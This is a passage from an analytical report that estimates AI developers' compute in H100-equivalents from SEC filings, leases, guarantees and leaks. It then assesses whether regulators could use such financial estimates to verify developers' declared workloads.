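| Vehicle | Where the chips appear | Where they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperion | Meta's capex and equipment, once it buys them; the vendors' revenue | Meta's lease and guarantee footnotes; the accounts of the venture and Blue Owl |
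| Valor | SpaceX's equipment, for the failed sale-leasebacks; Nvidia's revenue | SpaceX's disclosure about Gracias, which gives only payments |
| AI XPV Platform | Anthropic's right-of-use assets, after delivery; the revenue of Broadcom, Google or both | Anthropic's capex; Broadcom's guarantee note |

Every entry in the middle column is a dollar total that includes other things. It is unclear who is selling the chips to AI XPV Platform. Cape Fear Advisors says the vehicle pays Google for them, while Broadcom refers to having arranged the transfer of purchase agreements. If Google is the seller, the order is part of the $462.3 billion of contracted revenue that Google Cloud has not yet earned, and Google does not name the customers behind that total.

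The lenders' filings add almost nothing. Apollo and its insurance company report such debt by type of security, without naming the borrower.

### Maximum losses and chip counts

These arrangements are defensible because an investor who reads the footnotes can find the main risks. Cape Fear Advisors concluded that every party to the TPU vehicle had followed the disclosure rules, and that the information is scattered because the deal involves many companies. Broadcom had to state its maximum exposure, and did so while press reports still described the limit as undisclosed. Meta discloses the rent, lease term and guarantee threshold for Hyperion.

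Moody's accepts that companies can justify this accounting but considers it incomplete even for investors, because a tenant will probably have to pay either the renewal rent or the guarantee. It wants companies to update investors when the expected payout on a guarantee changes. Moody's may also add its own estimate of these costs to a company's debt.

Maximum loss is an unreliable guide to chip counts because it can change while the chips stay the same. Suppose all of AI XPV Platform's racks started on one day and Anthropic paid equal amounts over five years at 6% interest. After three years, about 44% of the debt would remain, and Broadcom's exposure would have fallen from $29 billion to about $13 billion, with every rack still running. An analyst who assumed the fleet had shrunk in proportion to the exposure would undercount the racks by more than half.

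The $29 billion is also a gross figure. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and either would reduce its loss. Taking over the lease would also transfer control of the chips, but not ownership.

Some exposures are tiny compared with the capacity behind them. CoreWeave leases data centers from developers that are VIEs, and in March 2026 it disclosed $82 million of prepaid rent for these leases. A few months of rent on a large site could exceed that, and the amount doesn't show the sites' power or addresses.

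### Following Alphabet's guarantees

An analyst can learn more by combining filings from several companies. Alphabet backs the rent at data centers whose owners it does not consolidate. In September 2025, it put its maximum loss on these backstops at $6.5 billion but did not list the sites covered. The landlords disclose more because they are much smaller companies and a single lease matters more to them. Hut 8 and TeraWulf each give a site's power and identify Google as the company supporting the lease.

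Epoch AI connected five such sites to Anthropic. At each one, a project company borrows money, builds the data center and leases it to Fluidstack, which supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the investors' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. The last column shows how many TPUs each site could power at 1,700 watts per chip.

| Site | Project sponsor | IT power | Debt | TPUs the site could power |
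|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | 222,000 |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | 122,000 |
| Abernathy | Joint venture with Fluidstack | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | 99,000 |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | 144,000 |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | 253,000 |
| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.2 billion | 840,000 |

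The sites have enough power for the racks AI XPV Platform is buying if those racks need only a little over one gigawatt. The locations also fit reports, relayed by Augment, that the TPUs would go to New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. Lake Mariner is in New York, Abernathy is in Texas and River Bend is in Louisiana. This is good evidence of where the chips are going, but it doesn't establish how many have arrived.

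Matching Alphabet's totals to particular sites is harder. The debts of Lake Mariner, Barber Lake and Abernathy add up to $6.2 billion, close to Alphabet's September figure of $6.5 billion, but this could easily be a coincidence, since much of the financing for Anthropic's buildout came together later, in early 2026. Google's support also covers different things at different sites. At River Bend, it covers the first 15 years of rent, about $7.0 billion, which is more than twice the project's debt. That is also more than Alphabet's $6.5 billion total, so the September figure probably did not include River Bend.

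By September 2026, Alphabet was guaranteeing $48.0 billion of leases. That would cover about 1,700 megawatts at River Bend's guaranteed rent of $28.6 million per megawatt, but only about 850 megawatts if every lease cost as much as Abernathy's 25-year lease, roughly $57 million per megawatt. The five sites' total of 1,428 megawatts is within this range, but Alphabet may also be supporting other sites, or guaranteeing only part of the rent at some of these five.

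A landlord may also name the tenant but not the guarantor. In July 2026, TeraWulf disclosed a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts to Anthropic at Hawesville, Kentucky, worth roughly $19 billion. It expected "an investment-grade credit" to support the payments but did not identify the company providing it. An analyst can attribute this capacity to Anthropic but cannot tell whether the lease is already counted in another company's disclosed guarantees.

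## What can be known about privately held developers

TeraWulf disclosed the Hawesville lease because it is a listed company. Anthropic, the tenant, was still private in July 2026 and did not have to disclose anything. Private companies in the United States do not normally file annual or quarterly reports with the SEC, so outsiders cannot see their capex, depreciation, lease footnotes or purchase commitments. A large private developer usually has audited accounts, but it shows them only to investors and lenders.

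Starting the process of going public reveals little at first. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. The notice gave no share price or number of shares and did not mention compute. Anthropic published the filing almost five months later. Until then, analysts had to work from leaks, figures that developers chose to publish, and the filings of suppliers and landlords.

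### Other companies' filings

Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 SEC filings that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, none of them Anthropic's own. Most came from investment funds listing their holdings, so the filings reveal less about compute than one might expect from their number.

Filings that cover compute tend to be most specific about the smaller contracts. SpaceX and TeraWulf gave the size of their contracts, while Google and Amazon, Anthropic's two largest suppliers, included its contracts only in much larger totals. Amazon reported the amount of its investment in Anthropic ($8.0 billion of convertible notes) but described the deal for its Trainium chips only as an "amended commercial arrangement".

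A supplier may also name a customer in one document and not in another, so an analyst who searches only SEC filings can miss contracts. Broadcom named Anthropic in its press release on the TPU financing but referred only to "a customer" in its SEC filing. CoreWeave announced a contract with Anthropic in April 2026, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, but Cape Fear Advisors found no mention of Anthropic in CoreWeave's SEC filings that year.

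Leaks can reveal plans before any filing does. The Star's *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google* (2026) relayed a report that Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements for over one gigawatt of US data centers. TeraWulf disclosed its 401-megawatt lease the following month, which may have come from one of the preliminary agreements. Such agreements can fall through, so the reported capacity was not yet under contract.

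### Two estimates for OpenAI

OpenAI has published its total capacity in gigawatts: 0.2 at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI first adjusts these figures for possible errors:

IT power = (disclosed power + rounding error) × definition factor × accuracy factor

The definition factor covers the chance that OpenAI was quoting the power of whole sites, including cooling. Multiplying the median values for the end of 2025 (1,900 megawatts, no rounding error, 0.99 and 1.04) gives about 1,950 megawatts. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI meant IT power, partly because a whole-site figure would leave OpenAI with only a little over 1 million H100e, which seems too low.

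As with CoreWeave, the model then divides each year's added power among the chips Nvidia was selling at the time. It keeps older chips in the fleet because OpenAI mostly rents under contracts lasting several years. This gives an estimate of 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, or about 890 per megawatt.

Epoch AI's second model starts from reports that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025:

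H100e = yearly spending rate at year-end ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

The spending rate at year-end is higher than the year's total when spending is growing. If spending grows smoothly by a factor *r* each year, the rate is:

spending rate at year-end = total for the year × ln *r* ÷ (1 − 1/*r*)

OpenAI's spending grew by a factor of 2.4, so this formula gives a rate of $10.2 billion at the end of 2024. If growth continued at the same pace, the rate was $24.4 billion a year later. At these rates, Epoch AI's results correspond to prices of about $2.30 and $1.70 per H100e-hour.

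| Date | Power model, H100e (90% interval) | Spending model, H100e (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

The 2025 estimates differ by 6%, which is good evidence because one model uses watts and chip sales and the other uses dollars and rental prices. The growth assumption has little effect on the result. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the company's 2026 compute spending at $50 billion in testimony. Calculating growth from that figure raises the spending rate at the end of 2025 to about $27 billion and the estimate to about 1.8 million H100e.

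Both models probably leave out the compute that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks this compute could be up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet.

For 2024, the spending model's estimate is 32% higher than the power model's. The two estimates would agree if OpenAI was paying about $3 per H100e-hour, roughly the market price for a one-year rental in 2023. OpenAI may well have still been paying 2023 prices for part of its fleet, so the lower estimate is more likely to be right. Epoch AI also prefers the power model, because OpenAI disclosed its capacity for the dates in question, while yearly spending has to be converted to a rate.

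OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 have also leaked. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the company had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and paid nearly half of those costs to Microsoft. That would be around $17 billion, more than OpenAI's entire reported cloud spending, even though it also rented from Oracle and CoreWeave. The payments to Microsoft therefore probably include more than compute, or the two reports define compute differently. The reported net loss also differs, at $60.4 billion in Cape Fear Advisors and $38.5 billion in Quartz (2026), although both give the same revenue and costs. This difference does not affect a chip count, but outsiders cannot resolve it without the accounts.

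Nvidia also wrote in its annual report that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its fiscal 2026 revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. OpenAI's growth in power capacity is consistent with this. It added 1.3 gigawatts in 2025, enough for about 720,000 GPUs at 1,800 watts each. At $40,000 to $50,000 per GPU, they would have cost $29–36 billion, or 13 to 17% of Nvidia's revenue. But "meaningful" could also describe a much smaller share.

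### Why Anthropic is harder to estimate

Anthropic had not published its total power capacity, so Epoch AI used an estimate from OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. In a memo to investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of its own. But Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, 42% as much as OpenAI.

Epoch AI gave more weight to the power estimate, with a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It also had to guess the mix of chips, since Anthropic uses Trainium and TPUs as well as Nvidia GPUs. It assumed that Trainium2 accounted for about 52% of the power and provided 754 H100e per megawatt, while the other chips provided 977. This gives an average of about 865 H100e per megawatt and a total of 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million.

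Anthropic's total was plausibly above 1 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI estimates that a campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e. A site in Mississippi with another 200,000 H100e probably serves Anthropic too, and Anthropic also rented large numbers of other chips from Amazon and Google. The chip mix has a limited effect on the estimate. Raising Trainium2's share of the power from 20% to 80% would reduce it by only 15%.

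Epoch AI suggests four possible reasons why Anthropic's share of the power is so much higher than its share of the spending:

- Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in 2025, so that it paid for only a few months of use;
- Trainium and TPUs may be cheaper to rent than Nvidia chips;
- Anthropic's chips may do less computing per watt;
- the power and spending figures may count different things.

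Lower efficiency explains only a little, because Anthropic's estimated compute is still 68% of OpenAI's when measured in H100e. Price could explain more. If Anthropic's spending grew smoothly, it reached an annual rate of about $10.8 billion by the end of 2025. Spread over 1.19 million H100e, that is $1.03 per H100e-hour, compared with $1.60 for OpenAI's fleet in the power model. A discount of that size is possible. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Google's TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed, although a cloud company would not necessarily pass on the whole saving.

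An analyst with only the spending figure who assumed that Anthropic paid OpenAI's price would have estimated about 770,000 H100e, which is below Epoch AI's interval. Spending was the main evidence available for the end of 2024. Epoch AI divided annualized spending of $3.58 billion by $1.95 an hour to get 209,000 H100e, with an interval of 145,000 to 298,000. If Anthropic was already getting much cheaper compute in 2024, that estimate is too low.

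### What Anthropic's S-1 added

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, let outsiders check some of the leaks. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs in 2025 were 160% of its revenue, according to Global Data Center Hub. If revenue was $4.5 billion, as earlier reports said, those costs were $7.2 billion, only 6% more than the leaked $6.8 billion. Press reports had also said that Anthropic planned to spend around $6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the actual figure was $5.6 billion.

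The new accounts also help test whether Anthropic added most of its capacity late in 2025. Compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, including $3.3 billion in the first quarter, an annual rate of about $13 billion. The annual rate at the end of December was probably between $10 billion and $13 billion, roughly 40 to 55% of OpenAI's. Late growth therefore explains at most part of the gap. The rest must come from cheaper chips, different accounting or an error in OpenAI's memo.

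Anthropic's capex of $482 million in the first half of 2026 is tiny compared with what it had promised to spend:

| Disclosure | Amount | Period or terms |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitments at 30 June | About $265.6 billion | Terms of 1 to 20 years |
| Leases not yet commenced at 30 June | About $321.4 billion | Starting between 2026 and 2028 |
| New or amended agreements after 30 June | About $245 billion | – |
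| Estimated TPU compute, not in the table of obligations | $125–150 billion | 2028 to 2031 |
| Purchase and lease obligations, 2 November amendment | $895.4 billion | – |
| Purchase and lease obligations, 10 November amendment | $900.9 billion | Through 2045 |

Purchase commitments were $54.6 billion and leases were $50.2 billion at the end of 2025, and both had grown about fivefold or sixfold by June 2026.

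Anthropic's capex is small because other companies buy most of the buildings and chips. Global Data Center Hub quotes the company's strategy as "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". A building lease can therefore enter the lease total before Anthropic has decided which chips to put inside. Counting all the leases as chips already on order would overestimate its future fleet.

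The measures in the filing overlap because the same money can be listed by contract type, supplier and date. For example, Anthropic's minimum payments to Google are also purchase commitments, so adding them to the purchase total would count them twice. A contract can also combine a lease of particular equipment with a minimum purchase of cloud services.

This is why press reports of the first filing gave such different totals. Anthropic had left its own total blank. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the commitments at roughly $800 billion, close to the $832 billion sum of the two June totals and the later agreements. Forlini gave $542–567 billion by adding $417 billion of other compute deals to the TPU estimate, which Anthropic had excluded from its obligations. Forlini's date for the $417 billion, 31 December 2025, cannot be right, because Anthropic's purchase commitments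 and leases totaled only about $105 billion at that date.

The first amendment gave the missing total. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported it as $895.4 billion, covering agreements signed both before and after 30 September. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) listed the minimum payments to the three largest clouds. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, which together make up about 31% of the total. The Amazon figure is close to the roughly $100 billion in earlier press reports. Reports in 2025 had valued the Google deal at only tens of billions of dollars, but Anthropic has expanded it since, including by nearly $7 billion in the week between the two filings.

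The 10 November amendment added $5.5 billion and more detail about timing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and about half of the total is due before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045, by which time Anthropic will probably have replaced most of the chips it uses now. Nasdaq had approved the listing of Anthropic's shares by 17 November, when the company filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

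These disclosures are far more detailed than anything available when Anthropic was private, but they are still mostly amounts of money. Anthropic names the four families of chips it uses (Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs), but the totals do not show how many of each it has, where they are or how many are already running. A minimum payment does not prove delivery; for example, Anthropic can cancel the parts of its Microsoft contract that Microsoft has not delivered.

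### SpaceX's S-1 and the price of compute

SpaceX disclosed more about physical capacity, putting the combined computing power of Colossus 1 and 2 at about 1.0 gigawatt in its S-1. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for part of that capacity through May 2029, with lower payments in May and June 2026. Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, as Willison (2026) quoted from the filing.

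Robonomics, in *SpaceX*, quoted another passage, in which SpaceX said it provides Anthropic with about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs. Chip counts like this are rare, and this one came from a supplier. It is consistent with Anthropic's announcement that Colossus 1 had more than 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts, and with Epoch AI's estimate of 230,000 GPUs and 340 megawatts. If Anthropic rents all 230,000 GPUs at Colossus 1, the other 95,000 must be at Colossus 2.

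Epoch AI estimated that SpaceX had around 1.1 million H100e left for its own lab in mid-2026, after subtracting Colossus 1 from a Colossus fleet of about 1.4 million. It did not subtract the 95,000 GPUs at Colossus 2. If those are GB200s, they provide another 240,000 H100e, and SpaceX had only about 0.9 million left. Google was due to start renting 110,000 GPUs in October, probably about 280,000 H100e, which would reduce the remainder further unless SpaceX added new chips.

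Anthropic's payments under the contract come to $15 billion a year, or about $3.30 per H100e-hour. Google's $920 million a month works out to about $4.50. Long-term prices in SemiAnalysis's August 2025 survey were only $1.30 to $1.60, so using them to convert SpaceX's rental income into chips would greatly overestimate the number of chips.

The same problem affects Anthropic's accounts. Its compute and infrastructure costs rose to $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo reported that $5.0 billion of this was for short-term compute, which Anthropic said cost significantly more than comparable compute under its long contracts. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX, $3.75 billion a quarter, may make up most of the short-term spending, because the agreement has a short notice period.

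If the short-term compute cost $3.30 per H100e-hour and the rest cost $1.50, Anthropic's spending would pay for about 2.2 million H100e. Using $1.50 for everything would give 3.0 million, nearly 40% too many. Both figures assume that all the spending went on chip rental, which it probably did not.

Estimates of future capacity are even less certain. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion over 12 months. That would pay for 9.4 gigawatts at $7.5 million per megawatt-year, the earlier estimate for a building with chips, but only 2.8 gigawatts at SpaceX's price, which Robonomics puts at roughly $25 million per megawatt-year.

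Contracts can also change quickly. The monthly payments in SpaceX's S-1 total about $44 billion through May 2029. Forlini reports that Anthropic had signed agreements with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029 by October 2026. Regulators can sometimes obtain more detail. Cape Fear Advisors found that SEC staff had asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the Anthropic contract itself.

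SpaceX did not disclose how much its AI lab, xAI, pays to rent chips from other companies, but Epoch AI estimated the amount at $300 million to $1 billion a year at the end of 2024. It based this range on two figures. SpaceX's AI research and development cost $1.176 billion in 2024, but that included staff, data and about $300 million of depreciation on Colossus, so the cloud bill was probably below that total. The only confirmed rental was a cluster of 20,000 H100s from Oracle, which would cost about $350 million a year at $2 per chip per hour.

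For 2025, adding the whole $1.85 billion rise in "infrastructure and cloud computing" costs to the top of the 2024 range gives an upper limit of about $3 billion. Epoch AI considers $1–2 billion more likely because the rise probably includes SpaceX's own networks and buildings. At $2 an hour each, that would pay for 57,000 to 114,000 H100e running all year, a small number compared with Colossus.

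The larger uncertainty is how many chips SpaceX itself was running. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 635,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. It gives a one-in-three chance that any of the next 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 were running by then. If all of them were, the total would be close to 890,000 H100e, well above the interval. The growth in SpaceX's equipment that year makes a higher total plausible.

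### OpenAI's S-1 and companies that never list

OpenAI's S-1 does not appear to be public as of early December 2026. The company said in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft and had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). By late October, Parekh (2026, *AI*) expected the listing in 2027. The delay could last longer, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that progress on self-improving AI might give the company good reasons to stay private for a time (The Decoder, *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*).

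If OpenAI publishes a filing like Anthropic's, outsiders can check its cloud spending and see how much it owes each major supplier. They may still have to estimate the number of chips from the power figures it discloses voluntarily.

Being part of a public company does not necessarily make an AI lab's compute easier to estimate. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. The last column is the top of each 90% interval divided by the bottom, so a larger number means more uncertainty.

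| Developer | Status at the end of 2025 | Estimated compute, H100e | Top ÷ bottom of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Private | 635,000 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | Private | 1.74 million | 1.8 |
| Anthropic | Private | 1.19 million | 2.0 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a public company | 1.58 million | 2.5 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Part of a public company | 996,000 | 2.7 |

The intervals are widest for the two labs inside public companies, because their parent companies report total spending but not how many chips the labs get. Epoch AI therefore assumed that DeepMind used between about a third and two-thirds of Google's working AI chips, and that Meta's lab used between a third and four-fifths of Meta's. The interval for xAI may be too narrow, but it is still easier to count the chips in Colossus than to estimate a lab's share of a much larger fleet.

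The private developers in the table are also unusually visible because they are large enough for journalists to obtain their accounts and for suppliers to mention their contracts. A smaller developer may appear in only one line of another company's disclosures. For example, the AI startup Reflection has agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for compute. That would rent about 46,000 to 62,000 H100e at the prices SpaceX charges Anthropic and Google, but the deal can't be used to estimate any chips Reflection gets elsewhere.

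A developer that never goes public could leave even less evidence. If it rented from a private cloud company such as Crusoe, neither company would have to publish the contract. If it bought its own chips through a server maker and put them in a private landlord's building, Nvidia would report the revenue without naming the developer. Lenders might know exactly how many chips it had if the chips were their collateral, but outsiders would have to look for the building or wait for a leak.

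## Whether financial estimates can check declared workloads

A regulator could check a developer's declared workloads by estimating the developer's total compute from company accounts and subtracting the compute declared for those workloads. If a lot is left over, the developer may be doing work it did not declare.

This subtraction covers only part of a regulator's job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between checking that developers use compute as they declare and ruling out undeclared uses. The second task requires accounting for all the work in known data centers and making sure there are no hidden ones. A financial estimate might help with that, but it can't show that a declared training run was the one the developer described.

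The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The accounts examined cover every entity that holds chips for the developer.
2. Money converts to chips within a known error.
3. An outsider can match the chips a company owns to the chips its developer uses.
4. The declaration uses the same units and dates as the estimate.
5. So a large unexplained remainder (estimated compute minus declared compute) indicates undeclared work.

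### Finding every holder of chips

A developer's accounts rarely cover all the chips it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and a developer can use chips held by a separate entity that it does not consolidate in its accounts. A developer trying to hide chips could also buy them through shell companies, which *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists among the ways to evade financial monitoring.

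A regulator can avoid much of this by starting with the sellers, since only a few companies supply nearly all AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have governments collect several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors and compare them with the clusters that companies declare. It argues that even secret government programs probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

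Outsiders have only the sellers' revenue, which is much less informative than sales records. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025. About a quarter of that compute, more than 3 million H100e, has no listed owner, and it exceeds Meta's entire fleet. A government with the sales records could identify the first buyers of that quarter, but later resales are harder to trace. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a few major distributors that sell to many small resellers around the world, and warn that companies can forge the paperwork.

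### The size of the counting error

Estimates of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 based on its reported cloud spending and on its disclosed power differed by only 6%, which is the best evidence that spending can be converted into chip counts. But each estimate has an error of roughly 25% or more. Averaging two fully independent methods with 25% errors reduces the error to about 18%, and reducing it to 1% would take 625 such methods.

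The typical error of these estimates is also probably unknown. Measuring it requires comparing many of a method's estimates with true chip counts, which few companies have published. The intervals in this field mostly reflect analysts' judgment about prices, chip mixes and delays. A regulator could fix this by collecting confidential chip counts from a dozen companies and testing the public methods against them, though a regulator with that power would have less need for the public methods.

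### From Meta's fleet to its lab

Meta is a hard case because its frontier lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, shares a fleet of chips with the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its social networks. The table shows the steps in Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025, from the chips Meta owned to the chips its lab used.

| Step | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips owned, H100e | 1.84 million | 1.42–2.37 million |
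| AMD chips owned, H100e | 458,000 | 344,000–614,000 |
| Both together, H100e | 2.31 million | 1.87–2.84 million |
| Share operating | 74% | 62–91% |
| Chips operating, H100e | 1.72 million | 1.31–2.29 million |
| Lab's share of those | 52% | 33–80% |
| Owned chips the lab used, H100e | 892,000 | 531,000–1.52 million |
| Rented chips, H100e | 91,000 | 0–279,000 |
| Lab's total, H100e | 996,000 | 606,000–1.64 million |

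The medians do not add up exactly because each one comes from a large set of simulated outcomes. To estimate the number of rented chips, Epoch AI divided a spending rate of $1.06 billion a year by $1.34 per H100e-hour. It also allowed for a 25% chance that none of Meta's rented capacity was running yet.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the lab's share, for which Epoch AI gives a range it calls "vibe-sy". Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capex would go to its core business, but the lab could still have received most of the AI spending. Suppose 70% of capex went to AI and 51% to the core business. The 30% not spent on AI would all count as core business, so recommendation systems would account for only 21% of capex. That is 30% of the AI spending, which leaves up to 70% for the lab. Analysts' guesses are closer to the middle. Some put recommendation systems at 50–60% of Meta's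 GPUs in mid-2025, and SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the compute Meta added that year to the lab.

If Meta declared that its lab used 700,000 H100e, the remainder could range from minus 94,000 to plus 940,000. Any declaration between 606,000 and 1.64 million would be consistent with the estimate.

The regulator could avoid guessing the lab's share by having Meta declare the work of the whole company. It would then compare the declaration with the chips operating, 1.31 to 2.29 million H100e. This range is proportionally narrower but still about a million H100e wide. The declaration would also include a huge entry for recommending posts and advertisements, which the regulator would have to verify. Google, Microsoft and Amazon would be harder still to check, because they also rent chips to customers. Epoch AI finds it "quite unclear" whether the largest hyperscalers use more compute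 for cloud customers, their own labs or their own products.

Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned about 590,000 H100e more than it was running, and attributes the difference to the time it takes to install chips. That is reasonable for a company with nothing to hide. But Epoch AI calculated the share of chips operating from a typical deployment lag, without observing the uninstalled chips, so its estimate can't distinguish chips waiting for installation from chips running at an undeclared site.

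Applying a typical lag to every chip can also mislead when some chips wait much longer than others to start running. Suppose a company owned 1 million chips a year ago and owns 2 million now. If every chip waits a year, 1 million are running. If two-thirds wait a year and the rest start at once, about 1.33 million are running, and an analyst who assumed a one-year wait for every chip would miss about 330,000 of them.

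### Capacity and work done

A financial estimate gives capacity on a date, while a declaration of workloads usually gives work done over a period. Avellar and Grunewald give the formula that connects the two:

operations = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, and companies do not report it in their accounts. A million H100s, each with a peak 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second, perform about 2.3 × 10^27 operations in 90 days at 30% utilization and 3.1 × 10^27 at 40%. The difference, about 8 × 10^26 operations, is several times the threshold some laws use to define a frontier model.

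The size of a declared workload also depends on which operations the rules count. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them later. If a developer recalculates the whole forward pass, its chips do about a third more work than the simplest count of training operations includes. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that excluding such recomputation, or abandoned branches of a project, would let developers omit large parts of their work. It proposes counting everything a project used and requiring an itemized account.

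A declaration and a financial estimate can disagree because they refer to different dates, which is easy to overlook. OpenAI's capacity more than tripled during 2025, growing about 10% a month. A declaration for the end of November and an estimate for the end of December would therefore differ by about 10% even if both were exactly right.

A regulator can fix most of this by prescribing how workloads are declared. If operators declare chip-hours instead of operations, the regulator doesn't need to know utilization. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips do, inspectors verify the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left unaccounted for to allow a violation.

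Verifying the entries is the hard part, because a developer can hide work by exaggerating how long its declared work took. If a job needs 875,000 chips at 40% utilization, a developer that claims 35% can declare a million chips and use the other 125,000 for undeclared work. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning parts of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust, but no such data center exists yet.

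### What one percent of a fleet could do

One percent of the compute Meta owned at the end of 2025 is about 23,000 H100s. Running for 90 days at 40% utilization, they would perform

23,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 × (7.776 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 7 × 10^25 operations.

The table compares this with four legal thresholds. Two come from a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in 2024, summarized in Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). A third comes from a BIS export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

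| Rule | Threshold | 23,000 H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 training operations | 7 times the threshold |
| California's SB 53 and the proposed BIS rule, large models | 10^26 training operations | 70% of it |
| Proposed BIS rule, large clusters | 10^20 operations per second | 46% of it, at 8-bit speed |
| BIS export rule, compute for Chinese-headquartered companies | 12 million units of "total processing performance", about 760 H100s | 30 times the threshold |

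The same chips would take 127 days to reach 10^26 operations, while 32,500 chips would take 90 days. Training with 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilization would double the speed and pass 10^26 operations well within the 90 days.

The run costs little relative to Meta's capex. It uses about 50 million chip-hours, which cost $65 million to $100 million at $1.30 to $2 an hour. Buying the 23,000 chips it needs at $40,000 each would cost $920 million, or 1.3% of Meta's 2025 capex. The low end of Epoch AI's interval for the chips Meta owned is 440,000 H100e below the median, which is 19 times as many chips as the run needs.

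The legal thresholds are now low, and a secret project at the frontier would need far more compute, but financial estimates could still miss it. A run of 10^27 operations in 90 days needs about 325,000 H100s, or 14% of Meta's fleet, which is less than the 19% by which the interval extends below the median.

The estimate does set an upper limit on the size of a run. Even if Meta owned 2.84 million H100e, the top of the interval, and used every chip on one project, it could perform only about 9 × 10^27 operations in 90 days. A regulator could therefore rule out a much larger run on Meta's own chips in that time.

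Some research needs very little compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less than eight H100-equivalents. Eight H100s cost around $320,000, which no company's accounts would show separately.

A large remainder would still be worth investigating. If Meta declared 500,000 H100e for the whole company when its accounts implied at least 1.31 million in operation, it would have to explain the difference of more than 800,000 H100e. The explanation might be innocent, such as spare chips, failed hardware or a customer's work. A small remainder is only weak evidence that the declaration is complete, because the declaration and the estimate could both omit the same hundreds of thousands of chips.

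### Research expense and cost of revenue

Even if the estimate of total compute were exact, a regulator would want to know what the chips were used for. The only breakdown by purpose in company accounts is between research and development expense and cost of revenue.

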